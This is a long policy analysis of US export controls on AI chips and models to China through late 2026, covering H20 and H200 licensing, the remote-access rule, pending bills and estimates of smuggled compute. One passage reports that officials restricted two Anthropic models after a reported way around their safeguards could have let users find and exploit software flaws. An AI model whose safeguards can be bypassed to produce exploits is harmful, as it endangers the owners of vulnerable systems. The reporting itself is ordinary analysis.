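BIS's controls on model weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved, without a new rule. A Chinese developer could then have freed American models from control by publishing the weights of a stronger one. Harithas also points out that a developer in a middle-tier country could escape the controls by publishing its weights. This would encourage open models, to which China was already the most prolific contributor.

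### May 2025: the Diffusion Rule goes unenforced

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025, so its opponents had four months to lobby against it. Nvidia and the software company Oracle objected publicly, while Anthropic asked the new administration to keep it. India and Israel complained about being placed in the middle tier. The Carnegie Endowment found practical faults, such as that a buyer could set up several shell companies and order 1,700 chips through each. It proposed lowering that allowance to about 300 H100s and doubling it each year for three years as chips improved. It still considered some system of tiers the best option, because smugglers would move to new countries whenever Washington restricted the old ones.

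Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It did not argue that new chips or training methods had made the rule's thresholds outdated. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told his officers not to enforce the rule.

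BIS promised a replacement but had not issued one by the end of November 2025, and the formal repeal also came later. On the day of the announcement, BIS published guidance warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of allowing American chips to be used to train Chinese models. Such guidance explains how BIS interprets its existing rules and does not set quotas.

The administration negotiated with individual governments instead. Days after the announcement, President Trump visited the United Arab Emirates, which had reportedly reached a preliminary agreement to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In November the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s for the Emirati company G42. That was 2.7 times the basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given the whole country, although a company with trusted status could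 have bought more by 2027. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that the government lacked the staff to negotiate dozens of such deals, and the six months between the visit and G42's approval are consistent with that concern.

### The H20 is restricted, then released

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The letter also covered any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. BIS thus limited the two properties that its 2023 thresholds had left out, without changing the thresholds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell and materials it had agreed to buy.

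Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls were helping Huawei, and he met Trump in July. Within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to approve H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to negotiations over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and China dominates. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology.

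In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. AMD agreed to the same terms for its own China chip. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for license applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet put the arrangement into a regulation.

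The restriction had kept H20s from China for about three months, too short a time to cause much delay by itself. A company that owns a year's worth of chip purchases and then misses three months of deliveries has 12 months' worth instead of 15, a 1.25-fold shortage. Under the lag formula, that shortage delays the company by about one month if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and by about two and a half months if it grows threefold.

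Beijing then prolonged the interruption. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over possible security flaws in the H20, and the government discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October, although Chinese companies had ordered over $16 billion worth before the restriction. Hyperdimensional's *Diffusion Confusion* had argued that China had been committed to making its own chips since Washington restricted ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019, and that selling it more American GPUs would not change this. The weak demand for H20s fits this view. It may also have been a bargaining tactic, since Chinese companies had reason to hold out for something better.

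### Trade talks, the B30A and the GAIN AI Act

The better chip under discussion was the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell design with about half the processing speed of the B300. Its TPP would have been about 12 times that of the H20. In August, Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. By early November the White House had reportedly told other agencies that it would not permit B30A sales, and Trump said in a television interview that the most advanced chips were for the United States.

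The talks with China had a clearer effect on another rule. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Under the earlier policy, a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of that month and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The suspension of the American rule began after it had been in effect for six weeks.

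Some members of Congress wanted to limit the administration's freedom to make such decisions. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. In October 2025 the Senate passed it as part of the annual defense bill. Nvidia argued that the act would restrict competition and that there was no shortage for it to solve. Microsoft, which would have been among the buyers served first, supported it. The White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final defense bill in early December. The Chip Security Act, which would have required exported chips to support location verification, had not become law either.

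### How long the rules lasted

| Rule or decision | Start | What changed | Lifetime | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined test of processing and link speed | October 2022 | BIS replaced it in November 2023 | 13 months | Chip design: the A800 and H800 |
| TPP and density limits, as applied to the H20 | November 2023 | BIS required a license in April 2025 | 17 months | AI methods, which made memory speed more important |
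| Controls on high-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | Nothing by the end of November 2025 | 12 months and continuing | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | BIS stopped enforcement in May 2025 | 4 months, nearly all before compliance was due | New administration and lobbying |
| Block on H20 sales | April 2025 | The government promised licenses in July 2025 | 3 months | Trade talks and lobbying |
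| Entity List rule for subsidiaries | September 2025 | BIS suspended it in November 2025 | 6 weeks | Trade talks |

The H20 gives the best evidence for separating the effects of technical change from those of policy change. The chip had the same processing speed and memory in July 2025 as in April, and the AI methods that made it useful had not become less important. No technical change can therefore explain why the government blocked the chip and then released it. In October 2023, by contrast, the same administration was pursuing the same stated aims as a year earlier, and it changed the rule because Nvidia had designed products that got around it.

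The causes of the April restriction are harder to separate. Technical concern about the H20 had been growing for months, but the letter also arrived while the United States and China were rapidly raising tariffs on each other, and officials may have wanted a restriction they could trade away. The change of party does not fully explain the events of 2025. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, but it also blocked the H20, which the Biden administration had allowed, and refused to allow sales of the B30A. The Carnegie Endowment described competing factions within the administration, which would explain why it loosened some controls and tightened others.

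Nvidia got around the first set of chip limits within weeks, but BIS left them in force for 13 months before tightening them. After the second set took effect, BIS waited 17 months before restricting the H20. Political decisions undid rules within weeks or months, usually by loosening them. Nvidia introduces a new generation of data center chips about every two years, so none of the changed rules in the table lasted as long as one generation. A Chinese company planning a data center had good reason to stockpile when it expected stricter rules and to wait when it expected looser ones.

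## The policy record, December 2025 to December 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if it paid the US government a 25% fee. AMD got the same terms for its comparable MI325X, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 calculates about 6.7 times as fast as the H20, so this was a much bigger concession than that summer's H20 licenses. But Beijing held the chips back for about eight months, and Nvidia stopped shipping them roughly three months after the first ones arrived.

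### What the January rule allowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into a rule on January 15, 2026. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. The B30A, the Blackwell chip that Nvidia had wanted to sell to China, would have had a TPP of about 28,000, so it does not qualify. BIS had previously limited the memory speed of Nvidia's chips only by letter. The new memory-speed limit counts separate memory chips but not memory built into the processor, so BIS would judge a design like Groq's mainly by its TPP.

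A chip under both ceilings still needs a license, but BIS decides each application on its merits if the exporter meets several conditions. One condition caps a company's exports of a product to China at half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, measured in TPP since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The cap stops growing once American buyers move on to newer chips. It also discourages chips made only for China, like those Nvidia designed around the earlier rules, because they have no American sales to count.

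Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order for their advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American buyers. That is hard to certify for newly made chips if every American AI company is short of compute, as Chris McGuire claimed, but it is easier for chips already in stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock and Chinese orders for more than two million, at around $27,000 each, according to Reuters' sources cited in TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026).

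Under the remaining conditions, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military use and list any customers from China or seven other places who will rent them. A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment, but only to confirm that the chips perform as the exporter claims. BIS says it will check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require anyone to inspect the chips after delivery.

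The rule does not mention the 25% charge. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the government raised tariffs at the same time on imported chips covered by the same performance thresholds, which gives it a way to collect the charge. The more favorable license policy covers only exports from the United States, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so an H200 has to enter the United States before it goes to China. The government can charge a duty when the chip arrives, which avoids the constitutional problem of taxing exports directly. At the reported price, 25% comes to $6,750 a chip.

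Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia had moved on to faster chips, so selling the H200 reduced the American lead by less than it would have two years earlier. That is a reasonable argument for releasing older chips over time, but it does not explain why December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, was the right time.

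### Beijing's limits on the H200

Supporters of chip sales, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The argument holds only if the Chinese government lets those developers buy the chips.

In early January, Chinese officials told companies to stop buying H200s while the government reviewed import conditions. They considered requiring each buyer to purchase some domestic chips as well, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). A week later, customs officials told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and other officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. One source quoted by TradingPedia called this "basically a ban for now". According to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process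 Eased by the US* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that China was rejecting the chip and outfoxing the American strategy.

Beijing partly relented in July. It told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could request H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The Straits Times reported in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) that the total might be under 200,000. Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* that this was less than half of what Chinese companies had asked for. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of training chips for now and still aimed at self-sufficiency.

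The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. This was hard to reconcile with the January rule, under which BIS still presumes it will refuse chips for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Putting the chips in Hong Kong or Macau might satisfy both governments, since these territories are outside the mainland but BIS includes them in its policy for China.

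The companies' orders show that developers wanted Nvidia's chips, which supports half of the case for sales. But Beijing decided how many they could have, with its own chipmakers in mind. If it admits only enough H200s to cover what Huawei cannot supply, the sales weaken the controls' effect on Chinese AI by giving China more compute, and they do little to hold back the Chinese chip industry because Huawei keeps its customers.

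A supporter could reply that Beijing changed course in July because its developers needed the chips, which is a kind of dependence. Teams that train on H200s also keep writing software for Nvidia's CUDA. But this effect is small because the limit is 200,000 chips, less than a tenth of the orders reported in January. Chinese companies also have good reason to make their software work on Huawei's chips too, since they might lose their American supplier at any time.

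### What Nvidia sold

By May 11, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The New York Times found that some other approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. These links make it harder to rely on the exporter's word that the chips are for civilian use, though they don't show that anyone would have used the chips for military work.

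In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Hopper family includes the H200 and the H20. If the sales were all H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 chips, a tenth of the number approved by May. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast.

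Kress gave no reason, and the January rule still allowed the sales. The decision is probably better explained by a political crisis over Megaspeed than by any change in the market. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping supply restricted chips to China. In late October the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive with links to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing has denied trying to spy on Huang. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors.

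The Times also reported that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. As of July, Commerce had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures reported by S&P Global (2026). On November 23 it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies.

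### From chips to models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models. A letter dated June 12 required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even an employee in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Users who bypassed the safeguards could have found unknown software flaws and written code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

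On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for one model, Mythos 5. On June 30 it withdrew the requirement entirely, 18 days after imposing it (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

A control on access restricts the use of models, the last step between chips and strategic effect. It works at once, while a chip shortage takes months to slow a developer down. It also makes distillation harder. But this letter applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory, and American customers lost access to the models too. A similar letter also could not stop anyone from running an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

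The letter also went beyond BIS's earlier positions. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered a model's weights, but the letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had suggested that it was not. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its legal authority.

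Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Letters let officials act quickly on a new danger, but developers have no published threshold for when a model might need a license. In November BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so the government now has even less in writing about which models it considers too dangerous to export.

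### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not import restricted chips could often rent them in other countries. The earlier rules arguably did not stop them, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license for advanced chips bound for a data center where companies based in China or 21 other places together have access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 750 H100s.

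DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would have taken about five months on 750 H100s. If training efficiency has risen threefold a year since then, a developer could now match V3 on 750 chips in 17 days, or in less than five days if it has risen sixfold a year. A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations would still take more than ten years at 40% of the chips' rated speed. The threshold therefore keeps Chinese companies from training frontier models in rented data centers without a license, but better methods will keep increasing what they can do below it.

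BIS also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning separate sites whose networks let them share work as a single system (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Training one model across several sites requires such links, but inference does not, so a Chinese company could serve users from many small, unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at each one.

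An older control limits this option. BIS now says it has always required a license for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including a company that uses more than half of a data center's computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The requirement applies even if the data center has fewer than 750 H100s. Companies that had read the control more narrowly may now be accused of violating it, and BIS advises them to report themselves.

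The following examples apply these provisions to chips with the H100's rating.

| Example | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A large Japanese data center rents 500 chips to a Chinese developer | No |
| It rents the developer 500 chips at each of two linked sites | Yes, because the total passes 12 million TPP |
| A Japanese data center with 600 chips rents 400 to one Chinese developer | Yes, under BIS's reading of the older control |
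| An American company imports 10,000 chips for its own data center in Malaysia and has no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report to BIS each month |
| A Malaysian company imports the same chips for the same purpose | Yes |
| The American company later rents 1,000 of its chips in Malaysia to a Chinese developer | Yes |

The Malaysian examples reflect a second part of the rule, which requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS sees a higher risk of diversion in these countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, but the limit on renting to Chinese customers still applies to them (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage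 over local ones in these countries. Holland & Knight report a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

BIS will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials when it reviews these applications, according to The National Law Review (2026). It has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Days before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

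Data centers that already rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The owner of chips already installed abroad also needs permission before it starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers. The rule covers indirect use as well, so chips that a European customer rents to train a model for a Chinese company may need a license.

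At the same time, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, quotas and low-volume allowance. It kept its claim to authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. WilmerHale expects the new threshold to affect more companies than the old allowance, which let a buyer order more than twice as much without a license. The two limits aren't directly comparable, because the allowance covered everything a buyer ordered, while the new threshold covers only the computing power that companies from restricted countries can use.

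The US government's policies on selling and renting chips are hard to reconcile. By May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to buyers in China, over 1,000 times the number that a foreign data center can now rent to Chinese companies without a license. Yet a supplier can cut off a tenant who breaks the rules, while the government cannot recover or switch off an H200 already in China. Renting also kept Chinese developers using American hardware that Chinese customs could not block. Licensed sales came with customer checks that many rentals lacked, but the new rule could have required the same checks for rentals and set a higher license threshold.

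### The dispute over authority, and who wrote the rule

BIS's legal authority for the rule is open to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer none of these things. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, and critics can reasonably ask why it wanted the bill if it already had that power. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law.

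BIS answers that it is regulating the chips. It already restricts exports according to how the buyer will use a product, and it treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer that needs its approval. This reasoning is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought legally before the rule existed than for new shipments, where an exporter can refuse to supply a data center that won't identify its customers. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise these parts of the rule.

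In its announcement, BIS (2026) unusually described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the administration had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. Kessler had told Congress in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although his agency was asking to more than double its enforcement budget.

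The authorship matters because BIS still has to implement the rule. It decides each license application on its merits, with no presumption of denial, so officials reluctant to enforce the rule could approve most applications without changing it. They could also give the smaller data centers little scrutiny. But the White House's involvement makes it harder for Commerce to drop the rule under pressure from Nvidia. Trade talks may be the greater risk, since the Treasury secretary led the American side in the 2025 negotiations in which Washington suspended another export rule.

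Lawyers had been waiting for the rule for some time, and Congress had been considering remote access well before Huang resigned, so the Megaspeed affair alone does not explain the rule. The affair may have settled the dispute inside the administration or brought the announcement forward, but no public record shows which.

### Three bills in the defense package

Congress has meanwhile tried to write stricter controls into law. On December 4, 2026, Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that negotiators had cleared three bills for the final version of the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last necessary approval on December 3. None was law yet. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, both chambers still had to pass it, and Trump had to sign it.

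The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a draft that would make it permanent. The bill would not restrict the H200. Since Trump already says that China should not have Blackwell chips, the ban would change little at first. It would be valuable because it would last through the next trade negotiation, since a president cannot suspend a law as easily as BIS can rewrite a rule. If Nvidia's chips kept improving at their past rate, they would roughly double in speed over 18 months, so Blackwell would be further behind the best American chips by the time a ban of that length ended.

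The bill also has provisions against remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centers. Depending on their wording, they could give the November rule the legal basis that critics say it lacks. An earlier version of the bill would also have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licenses and the chance to block them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That is a weak check on a president who favors a sale, since he can veto the resolution.

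The MATCH Act would have the administration negotiate with allied governments over sales of chipmaking tools to China by companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and then impose American restrictions on those companies. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill to let toolmakers service restricted machines already in China with American permission, instead of banning the work outright. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so how freely Washington grants permission could matter as much as the limits on new sales. Of the three bills, only this one would slow the growth of China's own chip supply.

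The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of tracking their location or checking inventories. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a House committee's March version, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final text keeps that deadline and Trump signs it in December, the requirement could begin as late as December 2027.

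The bills had support before November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, and a Senate committee's defense bill included it by July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own defense bill that month by 219 votes to 206. That bill had no comparable chip provisions. The Nvidia affair then made chip exports a prominent issue just after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. The leaders of both parties in the House backed adding restrictions to the final text.

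A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act at the same stage. The new bills have survived that stage, which is better evidence of their chances than their committee votes. On December 3 Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). His estimate looks low after Scott's approval. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign almost anything in the package because he wants the military spending.

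Nvidia has started to adapt before the vote. On November 30, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to install Nvidia software that can report where its processors are. An industry group Nvidia belongs to had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

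## Counts of chips: how much computing power China has and where it comes from

At the end of 2025, China's AI chips had roughly the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s. Smugglers had supplied about a third of it, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Both figures are uncertain because Nvidia cannot account for every chip it has sold, outsiders have to estimate Huawei's output, and smugglers hide their trade.

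### How analysts count chips

Most counts start with company accounts. Epoch AI takes the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report, divides it among their products and estimates how many chips of each type they sold. The results are most reliable for Nvidia, which has disclosed the most about its sales. But sales figures do not show where a chip is, whether anyone has installed it or who uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

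Customs records show which country a shipment entered. However, the trade data site World Trade Atlas explains that customs codes group AI chips with ordinary processors and computers, and that the value of imports can rise because prices rise. Comparing one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports sometimes reveals hidden trade.

Analysts estimate the number of Chinese chips from how many processors SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can make and how much memory is available for them. These estimates can easily miss parts that Huawei stockpiled or obtained covertly. Satellite images provide a separate check because large AI data centers need cooling equipment that is visible from above. But the images don't show which chips are inside, and analysts may overlook a small or disguised site. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower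 bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

Analysts convert different chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100. Epoch AI's totals imply values of about 0.8 for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 2.5 for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip.

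Like TPP, H100-equivalents ignore memory and software. Before the April 2025 ban, China had imported nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip generated one answer at a time, those H20s could produce as much text as 1.7 million H100s. Worldwide, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. H100-equivalents are therefore a better guide to how much a country can train than to how many users it can serve.

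### The American and Chinese totals

CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The Chinese total consisted of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. The total did not include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Those 4.6 million chips have as much computing power as 1.3 million to 2.6 million H100s, depending on how many were the stronger models of each type. The lower half of that range is more likely, because CSIS assumed that planned H20 deliveries would go ahead, but Washington and then Beijing interrupted them. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated Huawei's shipments for 2024 and 2025 at 1.3 million Ascends, compared with the 1.9 million that CSIS projected.

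Epoch AI's chip-import database, introduced in October 2026, combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it shows that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American advantage is therefore about seven to one in computing power, compared with three to one in CSIS's count of chips. In the lag formula, a sevenfold gap puts the country with less compute about nine months behind if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and about 21 months behind if it grows threefold. The gap is smaller for Chinese developers who rent chips abroad.

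These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so China has to increase its supply at the same rate to keep its share of new capacity.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), published in November, studies a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei runs its own chips. Epoch estimated the site's power use from its cooling equipment and combined this with company disclosures about the chips. It used signs such as blurred fan blades and parked cars to judge when each building had started operating. Epoch estimates that the site had as much computing power as 19,000 H100s in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026, when it drew 170 megawatts.

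That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The percentage implies that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, more than half of China's total at the end of 2025. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

The Horinger figures depend on assumptions about what is inside the buildings. Epoch believes the site uses Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and assumes that about 76% of its rack space is full, which is the reported average for the district. Horinger is also not evidence of how large a cluster a Chinese company could build with Nvidia chips.

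### Legal imports and chips made abroad for Huawei

The main estimates of the chips that reached China by the end of 2025 are:

| Source | Chips | Computing power in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A800s and H800s bought before the 2023 rule | 790,000 | 250,000 to 790,000 |
| H20s bought before April 2025 | about 1.5 million | 220,000 |
| Huawei Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 | 1.3 million | about 780,000 |
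| Smuggled chips | about 470,000 | 660,000 (likely range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |

With the median estimate for smuggling, these rows add up to between 1.9 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's total. They leave out chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals and A100s bought before the first controls.

Legal purchases were China's largest source of computing power until 2023. The A800s and H800s it bought have as much computing power as 250,000 H100s if nearly all of them were A800s, or 790,000 if nearly all were H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. China later bought a larger number of H20s, but these added less computing power for training.

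The H200 could have reversed this decline in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia sold China the equivalent of only about 89,000 in the quarter that ended in October, and then stopped shipments. The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. That is nearly seven times Nvidia's sales for that quarter, which is hard to reconcile with its accounts unless it still owned most of the chips. If the chips are there and Beijing admits them, they would add almost as much computing power as all the chips that Epoch estimates were smuggled by the end of 2025.

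Some of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C that found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Huawei shipped about 653,000 of these chips in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. If all of them had TSMC processors, they would account for about 520,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 90% of Huawei's output that year. The true figure is lower because SMIC made some of the processors. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled the foreign parts in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

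### How many chips smugglers supplied

Epoch AI made two estimates of smuggling. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted or were missing. The total came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, accounted for almost 90% of it. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accused employees of the server maker of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

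Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators find about a quarter of diverted chips, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled, and got 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, most of China's AI computing power would have come from smuggled chips.

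Two earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch borrowed part of its method, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems.

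Trade data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs records do not show which chips were in the servers.

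UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models* reports that Nvidia and Jensen Huang have defended Megaspeed, the customer at the center of these figures, saying that its data centers are legitimate and that Nvidia representatives inspected them. But Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia's inspectors had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The data centers could be legitimate even if the other 50,000 chips went elsewhere. Epoch allows that none of those chips may have reached China.

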